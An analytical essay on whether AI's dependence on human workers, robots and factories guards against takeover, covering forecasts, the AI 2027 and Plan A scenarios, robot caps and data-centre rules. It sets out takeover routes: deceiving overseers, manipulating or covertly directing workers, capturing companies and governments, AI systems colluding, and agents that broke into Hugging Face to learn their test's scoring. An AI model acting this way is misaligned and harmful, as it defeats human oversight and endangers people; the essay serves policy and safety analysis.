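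The forecast for 2027 is also open to doubt. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. McGrew believes that AI research depends more on hardware than on researchers. InternetUA reports his estimate that laboratories use their chips at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making discoveries. Full automation could raise that to 90%, a large gain that can happen only once. If these sceptics are right, AI able to attempt a takeover will arrive later, and the window will be shorter unless self-sufficiency is delayed as well.

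Subtracting one forecaster's date from another's also treats the two dates as unrelated, but an AI that replaced the best researchers would presumably work on robotics too. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The delays Cotra gave 80,000 Hours are a year or two for robots and at most a couple more years for regulation and physical bottlenecks. If AI became able to automate all white-collar work at the end of 2027, those delays would put self-sufficiency between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. The window would then last only 1.5 to 4.5 years.

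Lee's forecast should change much less, because he already expects intelligence to arrive long before capable robots. On his median forecast, AI able to attempt a takeover could still need people for almost half a century, though for some of that time it might be able to rely on people who followed its instructions.

### What would change their minds

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and how many humanoid robots factories make. If the hands were still poor, she would want to know whether engineers could build a great one for $100 million, which would suggest that the obstacle was money rather than knowledge. She expects general-purpose robot control, in which Google DeepMind made an advance in 2025, to improve meaningfully, and would expect robots to take longer if it stagnated. She would also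 think progress was slower if machines of any kind did not take over more of the work in chip factories and power stations.

Lee would watch the number, abilities and cost of humanoids, and how easily people can repair them. A rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids would convince him that he was wrong, even if their hands were bad, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Progress in specialised robots would not persuade him, since they still need people to carry parts and fix breakdowns. Epoch AI finds that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work, so the doubling of production every six months is not yet clear evidence against him.

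## The view that dependence is false reassurance

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without people, but people might lose control of AI long before then. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). An online supplement to their book, *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, grants that there is no digital realm apart from physical infrastructure. The book also accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, according to a review in The Spectator.

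Critics argue that AI needs people's labour but not their consent. Cobalt miners, fab engineers and data-centre electricians already keep AI running because someone pays them, and few of them have any say in what it does. An AI that gained control of their employers, or of the governments above those employers, could keep paying the workers and replace them whenever it chose.

The Spectator's reviewer is more hopeful, arguing that a machine that had to trick, bribe or frighten people would be showing its weakness, and that people could still pull the plug. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also points out that there is no single plug. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the most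 capable systems run across many of them, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A government could still cut the power to whole data centres, but it would first have to know that this was necessary, and the shutdown would disrupt everyone who relies on them.

Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Its success would depend a good deal on the method it used.

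### People who work for AI

An AI without robots could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people into working for it. Payment is the simplest, and AI agents can already hire people online. The Blaze's *AI bots are hiring humans now*, a hostile opinion piece, describes a website where agents post tasks and people bid to do them, often for cryptocurrency. The jobs include picking up a package and attending an event. One listing offers a dollar for following a social media account, and another offers $100 for a photograph of the worker holding a sign that says an AI paid for it. The site's founder used the sign to promote the site, so some of this demand is advertising. Listings also show only what someone offers. Judging whether AI agents are becoming important employers would require counts of completed jobs and of the people who depend on the income.

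Even a busy website of this kind would fall far short of providing a workforce that could run a chip factory, because fab engineers train for years and have to turn up every day. But an AI that controlled the chip company would not need to recruit these engineers, since the company already employs them.

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion involves vulnerable people. The Spectator describes Big Sis Billie, a chatbot that convinced an elderly man in New Jersey to set out for New York to meet her. He fell while hurrying for his train and died three days later. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, cites people with "AI psychosis", some of whom have wrecked their lives because they believed a chatbot had shown they were historically important. It concedes that these people are probably more prone to mental illness than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect more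 of the population.

Several readers of the essay were less sure. One expected AI to surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it surpassed them at persuasion, because evolution has strongly favoured persuasive people and hardly favoured mathematicians. This reader admitted that AI had already written persuasive comments on an internet debating forum. Another answered that such forums reward careful, well-researched argument, which is a different skill from founding a cult. A third noticed that people who fall in love with chatbots seem to be mostly older, and seldom the young engineers and security experts whose help an AI would most need. These are impressions, but there is a gap in the evidence. Although chatbots have moved individuals to act, sometimes disastrously, nobody has yet seen one hold a large skilled workforce together.

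Paid or deceived workers can also quit or talk. Suppose that an AI needs n people to keep a secret, and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that the secret survives the year is:

P = 0.99ⁿ

With ten people, P is about 90%; with 100, about 37%; and with 1,000, roughly one in 23,000. A large conspiracy of bribed workers would therefore not stay secret for long. But the calculation assumes that the workers know something worth exposing, and people who believe they work for an ordinary company have no secret to give away.

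AI-directed labour would make this easier. A worker who wears a camera and follows instructions through an earpiece does not need to know what the job is for. The AI could split a suspicious project among people who never meet, watch them through their cameras, and dismiss anyone who refused. This would work best for tasks that need little skill, such as picking up the right cable, since a task like welding still takes practice. Lee hopes that people would not put up with a society run this way, but they might accept the work if it paid well and looked like any other job with a demanding manager.

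### Whether a few thousand workers would be enough

Cotra worries that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers. Simple arithmetic supports this worry as it applies to recruitment. A thousand people are about one in eight million of the world's population, and an AI could probably find that many volunteers without threatening anyone. Ten million people would be one in 800, and no company employs that many.

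An AI that recruited a thousand loyal workers at a power station and a data centre would also have to protect them, and they could not hold out for long against a government that still had an army. If the AI had already taken over the army, it could command far more than a thousand people. So a small workforce is not what makes a takeover possible.

The number of workers an AI needs matters more for what happens after a takeover. Workers need food, medicine and somewhere to live, so an AI that needed ten million of them would also have to keep farms, hospitals and much of ordinary society going. An AI that needed only a thousand could feed them from warehouses for years, so it could kill or abandon almost everyone else without shutting itself down, well before it was self-sufficient. Cotra's point is therefore strongest as a warning about near-extinction.

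Lee doubts that AI would spend long at that stage. In his discussion with Cotra, he said that an AI which needed only a thousand bodies could use bad humanoid robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them. He thinks a machine-run society would need the work of tens of millions of people, and poor robots become a problem at that scale. If he is right, the minimum human workforce might stay in the millions until robots became cheap and reliable, and then fall quickly to zero. If Cotra is right that a few thousand people could handle what robots cannot, there might be several years when AI needed only a small captive workforce.

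### Capturing a company or a government

A government already commands the labour, police and factories that an AI without robots would lack. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over a country by helping ambitious people to power. The AI would back several at once, drop those who failed and give more help to those who made progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever industry and weapons they wanted, and Stalin got the atomic bomb this way. A dictator who worked for an AI could order people to build chip factories, power stations and robots, and AI surveillance would make it easier to check that they obeyed.

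The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who held that societies resist such attempts because people notice strange events and push back, whereas software stays broken until someone fixes it. Someone who shares the friend's view could add that dictators were lucky. The essay answers that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could also wait for a crisis or help cause one.

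A few determined people can capture a state, as history shows, but successes are better recorded than the many failures, which the essay partly concedes. Each failure would also leave witnesses. If an AI backed ten would-be rulers and nine failed, those nine might be angry or talk about what it did, and the tenth might decide to switch it off once in power.

An AI company would be a smaller and nearer target. According to the essay, the heads of such companies would be unusually easy to win over, because they already believe that AI will turn out well and are proud of what they have built. An AI that controlled a leading company could reach almost a billion chatbot users and slip spyware into the code the company's models write for other firms.

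One reader asked what an AI would do with all its power if it still couldn't run civilisation without people. Another replied that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. The same reader pointed out that, apart from the takeover, events would look much the same if alignment really had been solved. Governments that saw confident developers and a rapid build-up of robots would therefore learn little about whether alignment had been solved.

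Competition between AI systems might make capture harder. A reader suggested that power might end up more evenly spread if every politician and company had an equally persuasive AI. That would be some protection as long as the systems had different loyalties and did not make deals with one another.

### Getting people to build the robots

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows an AI that does make such a deal. An American company called OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research but has different goals from the ones its developers intended. Some researchers find warning signs, but an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

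Agent-5 gains influence by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours between politicians and shows the oversight committee reassuring evidence. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In December 2027, probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, there is no robot economy yet. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup, but it keeps working through existing institutions because people could still shut it down. Its dependence on people deters an open attack but does not stop it from gaining power through those institutions.

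In *AI 2027*, the robots come in 2028. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives regulations. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for enormous salaries and build factories to Agent-5's designs, following its directions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. The AI needs little trickery to get people to deploy it because, in the words of a shorter version of the scenario, "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

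In 2029 the United States and China publicly agree to replace their AI systems with a joint successor meant to serve both nations. The successor actually serves the goals of the two existing systems, which secretly agreed in 2028 to support each other against people. Most people now live comfortably on a state income, and only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that a misaligned AI could turn on people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario is thus consistent with Cotra's view that AI has to become self-sufficient before it can cause human extinction. But people lose control about two and a half years before the killing, while AI still needs them to build its factories.

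Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, accepts that superintelligent AI would at some point be held back because it couldn't act directly on the physical world. But he expects such systems to pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him.

This part of the scenario is the easiest to check against present-day industry. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Even with a surge in demand, Epoch AI thought it plausible that factories would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year only by the end of 2030. *AI 2027* has a higher figure two years sooner. That date looks early, but the comparison does not refute the scenario, because its robots need not all be humanoids and superintelligent AI designs them to be cheaper to make than today's.

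If production then doubled every year, the factories would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, or about 60 million if it doubled every six months. Either number would meet Cotra's estimate of millions of bodies, but not Lee's of 100 million or more. Slower factories would postpone the killing, but they would not have prevented the loss of control in December 2027, which depended on advice and lobbying.

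### New biology and very small machines

An AI might not need mines, fabs and robots if it could invent much smaller machinery. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use algae to show that this is physically possible. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population can double in less than a day. Algae, like all living cells, contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Much the same machinery builds porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria, so Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that understood it well enough could make it build other things.

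They also expect an AI to improve on nature. The forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. Evolution uses proteins anyway, because small random changes to them often produce something that still works. Evolution also cannot redesign a body from scratch, as an engineer could. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet, because the giraffe inherited the layout from fish, which have no neck. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical examination on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the best-known version of the idea to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky imagined diamond-like artificial bacteria that copy themselves using sunlight.

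Microscopic machines can copy themselves, as algae do, but an AI also needs computers, and nothing in nature makes chips. To make the AI self-sufficient, its tiny factories would have to produce chips or some equivalent, then power and repair them. An AI could conceivably design an organism that kills people long before it could design one that keeps its data centres running. If it released the lethal organism at that point, it would destroy the workforce it still needed.

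The main objection is that new technology takes experiments, which thinking faster does not speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if experiments take up a share e of a project and AI does the rest s times faster:

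speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

Suppose human scientists would need thirty years to develop self-copying machines that could maintain AI, including ten years spent waiting for laboratory results. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need those ten years. If it could reduce the waiting to one year, it would finish in about a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very intelligent AI to find ways to spend less time waiting for experimental results. It could learn more from existing data, run many quick, unreliable tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its theories is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and did most of its mapping in the last two years, using better methods. They also cite general relativity, which astronomers had to wait years to test during a solar eclipse. The theory already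 explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and they argue that careful thinkers could tell it was right without waiting for the eclipse.

Neither example shows how long the laboratory work would take. The genome project still took thirteen years, although its last two years suggest how quickly work can go once the right tools exist. Einstein could use precise measurements of the planets, which are a fairly simple system. A living cell has thousands of interacting parts, and published measurements come from many laboratories with different instruments and practices. Those measurements may not contain enough information to design a new kind of organism, however cleverly an AI reads them. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares think experiments would hardly slow a superintelligence, but there is no data from a superintelligence to test either view.

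Until laboratories were fully automated, an AI that took this route would also need people to run its experiments, and they might notice what it was doing. But this is a weaker safeguard than the need for millions of workers across the AI production chain, because a few laboratories are much easier to staff.

### AI that does not consider its own survival

Dependence deters an AI only if the AI wants to survive and correctly judges what it needs to do so. An AI might achieve its goal through the attack itself and no longer need to exist. It might wrongly believe that it had enough robots and spare parts. Or it might pursue some narrow task without considering what would happen to it. As AI Impacts points out, both sides can lose a conflict. An AI could kill people even if it later broke down without them.

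Some evidence of such recklessness came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents did this even though they all ran on machines that people maintained and could switch off.

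The break-in supports two of the critics' claims, that AI can act against outsiders over the internet without a body and that large numbers of agents can work together when their developers think they are separate. But METR's account does not show the agents securing their own power supply or recruiting people to maintain their hardware. They seem to have ignored their physical dependence, which is a different problem from planning to overcome it.

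### Which routes change the window

The window closes when AI becomes self-sufficient, so an AI can shorten it by getting people to build its robots. In *AI 2027*, the window lasts about two and a half years, from when Agent-5 might have managed a coup until it can survive without people. If the factories had taken four years longer, the window would have lasted six and a half years, but an AI would have been in control for nearly all of that time.

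Very small machines could remove the window if an AI could develop them almost as soon as it could attempt a takeover, and if the machines could also make its computers. If the experiments needed to develop them took ten years, ordinary robots might close the window first.

Hiring people or capturing a government does not by itself make AI self-sufficient. Either may let AI attempt a takeover earlier, without waiting for robots, which would make the window longer. But the extra years would help little if people had already lost control of the companies and governments that could have used them. A captured government could also order the robots AI needs, which would shorten the window.

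If an AI ignored its own survival, neither date would change. It would still need human labour, but the threat of losing that labour would not restrain it.

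## The view that robots and automated factories should be slowed on purpose

People could keep the window open longer by slowing the robots and automated factories that AI would need to maintain itself. This would delay AI's self-sufficiency without making it able to attempt a takeover any sooner. AI might still become just as intelligent, but it would need miners, electricians and chip-factory engineers for longer.

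Robots also look easier to restrict than AI research, because they are built in factories from parts such as gears, motors and batteries, while a better algorithm may be a few lines of code that one researcher can email to another. Slowing production would leave a misaligned AI with fewer robots to fight with. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo said that once superintelligent AI commands a robot army, the police and armed forces no longer hold the real power. Under the policy, people would go without whatever the missing robots would have made for them.

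Kokotajlo does not want to delay all automation, however. He thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. If those other jobs included mining, chipmaking and power-station repairs, AI would become self-sufficient sooner. Anyone who wanted to slow AI research and also keep AI physically dependent on humans would have to choose which other jobs to automate, perhaps allowing AI in offices and hospitals while keeping robots out of chip factories.

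### Plan A and its robot cap

The most detailed proposal for a robot cap, a legal limit on how many robots a country may make or operate, is a small part of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group published this scenario, which it calls Plan A, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree around 2029 to stop racing. They take joint control of the AI chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. Inspectors could find about 98.5% of those chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario. Companies may then improve AI only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as capable as the best human experts and use it for alignment research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the deal collapses,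 each side can destroy the chips the other has added since the deal began. The group thinks something like Plan A has a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

Even with AI paused at that level, the economy grows extraordinarily fast. Kokotajlo compares the AI systems to a new population that can do only desk jobs at first, and physical jobs too after it gets robots. This population doubles once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Once it outnumbers people, the whole economy grows at nearly the same rate.

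The governments in the scenario respond by confining AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all the countries in the deal monitor much as they monitor the data centres. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons: without monitoring, someone could use new medical technology to make a biological weapon, and unequal growth could start an arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. In *AI 2027*, governments instead use special economic zones to waive regulations.

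The same governments set up a cap-and-trade system for robots and chips. Each government fixes a total, issues permits for that amount and lets companies trade them, as some governments already do with pollution. The governments limit growth in robot and chip production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, about one for every four people, and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

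In the scenario, governments use the money from permits to pay a dividend to citizens, most of whom will soon have no job. If the American government sold 80 million permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per person. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033, so the robot permits alone could cover it.

The permit price of $200,000 looks low, though. By Forethought's estimate, a robot that did the work of six people would save its owner $240,000 a year, so the permit would pay for itself in ten months. If robots lasted several years, companies competing for a fixed number of permits should bid much more. That price would make sense if cheap AI labour had already pushed wages down, or if robots did less work than Forethought assumes.

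Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We’re not exactly de-growthers", and told 80,000 Hours that the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles. The governments adopt it because they fear very fast growth will be destabilising and because it brings in revenue. He did not mention keeping AI dependent on people.

### How the fourfold limit works

A limit on growth could apply to the number of robots a country makes each year or to the total it has. *AI 2040* applies the fourfold limit to production, but its figure of 80 million reads more naturally as a total. The difference matters most in the first few years. Suppose a country has 10 million robots that never wear out and makes 1 million a year. If the limit applied to the total, the country could have 40 million after one year and 640 million after three. If it applied to production, the country could make 4 million, then 16 million, then 64 million,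 and would have 94 million after three years. From then on, the total would grow about fourfold a year under either rule, but it would stay nearly a year and a half behind under the production limit.

The cap allows fourfold growth a year, which is two doublings, but Kokotajlo says it effectively limits growth to about one doubling a year. He is referring to the whole economy, which grows by around 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, doubling about every 13 or 14 months. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's scenario, world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

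Robots and chips can multiply faster than the economy while they are a small part of it. But by Kokotajlo's reasoning, once machines do most of the work, fourfold growth in machines should bring close to fourfold growth in the economy. To keep the economy to one doubling a year, the governments would eventually have to tighten the limit to about twofold, unless a shortage of something else, such as energy or land, held growth to that rate.

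### When a limit would slow anything

The time a country needs to reach a given number of robots depends on how many it starts with and how often that number doubles:

time = log₂(target ÷ start) × doubling time

A thousandfold rise, for example from 100,000 robots to 100 million, takes about ten doublings. That means 5 years if the number doubles every six months, 10 years if it doubles every year, and 30 years if it doubles every three years.

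A limit of fourfold growth a year in the total number of robots allows two doublings, so it slows growth only if the number would otherwise double in less than six months. A twofold limit slows growth if the number would otherwise double in less than a year. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take under each limit.

| Doubling time without a limit | No limit | Fourfold limit | Twofold limit |
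|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |

Plan A would limit robots and chips to fourfold growth a year, but most estimates of growth in the first years after full automation are too low for that limit to matter. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* looks at the transition to such an economy, assuming that robots and AI replace workers but every industry keeps its present techniques. Only a small part of American industry now makes the equipment that other industries use, and that part would have to grow first. Energy production would therefore take about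 six years to grow fourfold, with the first doubling taking about four.

A small industry can grow faster than a whole economy. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, which is exactly the fourfold annual limit. Based on other industries that expanded rapidly, Epoch AI finds that production of four-legged robots might double every five to eight months. At five months, output would grow more than fivefold a year, and the limit would slow it slightly. But new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, so today's methods could hardly sustain a much faster pace. The limit would matter far more if Forethought is right that very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

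Permits are expensive in *AI 2040* because it predicts that growth will outrun the limit. If robots multiplied more slowly, companies would have more permits than they could use, and a permit would be worth almost nothing. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses, quotes Timothy Lee, who found the whole plan so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. If robots take as long as Lee expects, a fourfold limit would cost the economy very little beyond inspectors and paperwork.

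The number of robots matters as much as its growth rate for preserving physical dependence. Plan A's American limit for 2032 is 80 million, far above the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need. If the limit grew fourfold each year, it would reach 320 million in 2033 and 1.28 billion in 2034, above even the highest number Lee considers. AI would also need those robots to be running mines, fabs and power stations, but the cap would not stop it from becoming self-sufficient.

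A cap meant to keep the window open would have to be much stricter. If a country allowed a million robots and let the number double every three years, it would reach ten million after ten years. It would also give up most of the growth that pays for Plan A's dividend.

### What to count

A government that wanted to limit robots would first have to define "robot". If a cap counted every robot equally, robot vacuum cleaners would soon use it up. If it covered only humanoids, companies would switch to machines with wheels or arms bolted to the floor. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that a robot's shape affects its safety, its cost and how easily people can repair it, and that its size and appearance can affect how governments regulate it. None of these properties measures how useful the robot would be to an AI trying to operate without people.

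Rules that count machines would also reward companies for making each machine do more. If every robot needed a $200,000 permit, a manufacturer would rather sell one large robot with eight arms than four robots with two arms each. A government could count arms, motors or hours of work instead, but manufacturers would look for ways around those measures too.

Abilities would be a better guide than shape, but they are harder to write into law. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry most about robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run powerful AI on board. They fear that enemy states, criminals or a misaligned AI could hijack such robots after people have bought them in large numbers. In one of their examples, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to oil tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach,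 while others block the roads and railways that emergency services need.

Each of these abilities also makes a robot worth buying. Vermeer and colleagues find no straightforward rule that would limit the risky combinations without holding back innovation, and "few—if any" comprehensive options that a country could adopt without endangering its competitiveness. Software updates make the problem worse, since they may give a robot new abilities overnight after an inspector has approved it. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, requiring set levels of security, favouring specialised machines over general-purpose ones, and banning the most dangerous combinations.

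Preferring specialised robots would also help preserve AI's physical dependence on people, although it was suggested for other reasons. Specialised machines would not do the scattered tasks that Lee expects to keep people necessary.

Governments could limit parts instead. *Physical AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the companies that supply robot hardware and software. Precision gears are an obvious part to limit because they are the main shortage in Epoch AI's calculations. But other machines use these gears too, and a country that wanted to cheat could probably build a secret factory to make them.

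AI chips are easier to limit because they come from only a few factories. One contributor to AI Futures Project's plan would rather heavily restrict the chip supply than build many new data centres, and thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But it would delay both AI able to attempt a takeover and self-sufficiency, so the window might not get longer. Even so, it can be hard to define which chips to limit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A might have to include ordinary computers in the cap, or require manufacturers to redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

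Limits on buildings would meet similar difficulties. If a law against unattended data centres only required people on site, an operator might hire a guard and leave the repairs to robots. The law would have to require that people do the repairs, or at least that the building could not run for long without people. Chip fabs are already highly automated, so a ban on automated fabs would need to specify which tasks people must keep. Maintaining and adjusting the machines would be sensible choices, because these tasks depend on knowledge that is not in the manuals.

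AI-run construction is even harder to define. A cap on robots would not cover a building site where people follow an AI's instructions, even if they were building a robot factory. A ban on AI management would cover that site, but it might also cover a contractor who used AI to schedule concrete deliveries.

Special economic zones avoid part of the problem, because inspectors can watch everything inside a zone without deciding whether each machine is a robot. Governments would still have to decide which industries belonged there. Copper and other minerals also have to be mined where they are found, so either the zones would have to extend to those places or people would have to keep working the mines outside them.

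### Agreeing on a limit

One generally sympathetic reviewer of Plan A expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. There is no obvious number for the two sides to agree on. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. Disputes about what counts as a robot would require complicated compromises, which might delay the agreement on AI.

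*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan more broadly, arguing that the deal mainly lets each country see what the others are doing, while what they ban depends on bargaining power. A robot cap negotiated this way would probably favour whichever country could most easily walk away.

Plan A's cap on robots would make it harder for either side to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal broke down, but this matters little while robots are scarce. The reviewer therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and negotiating about them a year or two later. But a cap in 2032 might come too late to protect jobs, because the reviewer's median forecast for a large employment shock without regulation is 2031. American voters might demand a cap before then, while the Chinese government might face less pressure to match it. Democrats might want strict limits to save jobs, and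 Republicans might want loose ones to create wealth. The reviewer is unsure whether an international cap is worth pursuing.

To preserve physical dependence, governments would have to act sooner than either of those dates suggests. A cap is easiest to enforce, and costs least, before companies have bought millions of robots and arranged their factories around them. A separate agreement could start with the industries that AI depends on and leave farms, warehouses and homes for later.

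Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese AI companies build on American progress, so slowing that progress also slows them. This reasoning works less well for robots. According to RAND's paper, many of the leading humanoid makers are Chinese, so an American cap would leave most of them free to expand.

China and the United States are both trying to speed up robotics. In February, CGTN (2026) reported that companies owned by China's central government had formed a consortium with private firms and universities to speed up work on AI for robots. One of its five priorities is high-quality data, which robot models still lack. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* calls faster adoption a vital part of growth and says American manufacturers will be 2.1 million workers short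 by 2030. A government that wants robots to fill a labour shortage will not readily agree to limit their numbers.

### Rules that already exist or are under discussion

The clearest recent limits on AI's physical infrastructure apply to data centres. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centres, which lasts up to a year. The state is using the time to write rules that protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that the order covers projects needing more than 50 megawatts, and that officials will also study water and air quality. Data centres and other projects that together need more than 12 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the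 state's grid.

Other states may follow. Fourteen legislatures have introduced bills to restrict new data centres, and Maine's passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it. So far, cities and counties have imposed most of the restrictions. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that supporters of AI fear New York's order will embolden Democrats elsewhere. New York's legislators want to go further, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) describes a stricter bill that was on its way to the governor at the start of December.

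New York's order avoids the problem of definition that makes robots hard to regulate, because megawatts are easy to measure. But it doesn't cover robots or fabs, and developers can build in another state. If enough states adopted similar limits to make computing power scarce, they might delay AI that could attempt a takeover, but they wouldn't necessarily delay AI self-sufficiency.

Most proposals that do concern robots have other aims. Barrientos, in *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*, describes a blueprint in which OpenAI suggests taxing robots, setting up public funds that own shares in AI, and moving to a four-day week when AI pushes unemployment past a certain level. Its purpose is to help people who lose their jobs. Unlike a cap, a tax lets companies buy as many robots as they are willing to pay for. If a robot saved its owner $240,000 a year, a tax of $20,000 a year would raise money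 but would hardly slow adoption. Some labour contracts restrict automation directly, also to protect jobs.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable limits on AI itself in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They want companies to use computing power more efficiently, so that universities and small firms can afford to compete and AI does less damage to the environment. A more efficient AI system needs fewer chips and less electricity, and fewer people to supply them. Their policy could therefore make AI slightly less dependent on human labour.

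In the American debate about humanoids, people often propose restrictions on national security grounds. RAND's paper suggests that the United States might defend its own robot makers and counter China's efforts to dominate the industry, because Chinese robots in American homes and factories could spy or commit sabotage. Sobolik's *Embodied AI* (Hudson Institute, August 2025) also treats the technology as a contest with China.

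The purpose of a rule affects how long it lasts and what it allows. A moratorium to protect the grid can end once there are enough power stations, and a robot tax may lose its supporters once displaced workers have another income. A ban on Chinese humanoids would let American companies make as many as they liked, and might encourage them to build more factories by removing their cheapest competitors.

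## Whether the approach to AI self-sufficiency can be monitored

Megawatts and robots are fairly easy to count, but neither number measures how close AI is to operating without people. Cotra's proposed map of the AI production chain would measure this directly by showing how many bodies, machines and power plants sustain millions of AI systems, and how many people could die today without affecting those systems. Cotra thinks a milestone short of self-sufficiency, such as AI needing only 10,000 people, will probably be more directly useful to policymakers.

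The count would also test Cotra's disagreement with Lee. If Cotra is right, machines should visibly take over more of the chain within a few years. Lee forecasts that the number of people per chip will fall but the total will stay high as companies expand, so researchers would have to track both numbers. They could start from a map like Globaia's, which shows the flows of materials, equipment and power between sites, and estimate the number of essential workers at each site.

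### Counting the people behind one data centre

Staffing figures for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, show how uncertain even the first step is. Gizmodo cites documents, seen by Bloomberg, that promise "at least" 57 full-time employees. One of the site's developers expected more than 100, including turbine operators, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Construction Owners gives about 300. A fact sheet from Oracle (2025) gives nearly 1,700, but includes a nearby expansion. The highest figure is about thirty times the lowest. Some of the gap must come from differences in the dates and areas covered, and a company that wants a county to welcome its campus also has reason to choose a high figure.

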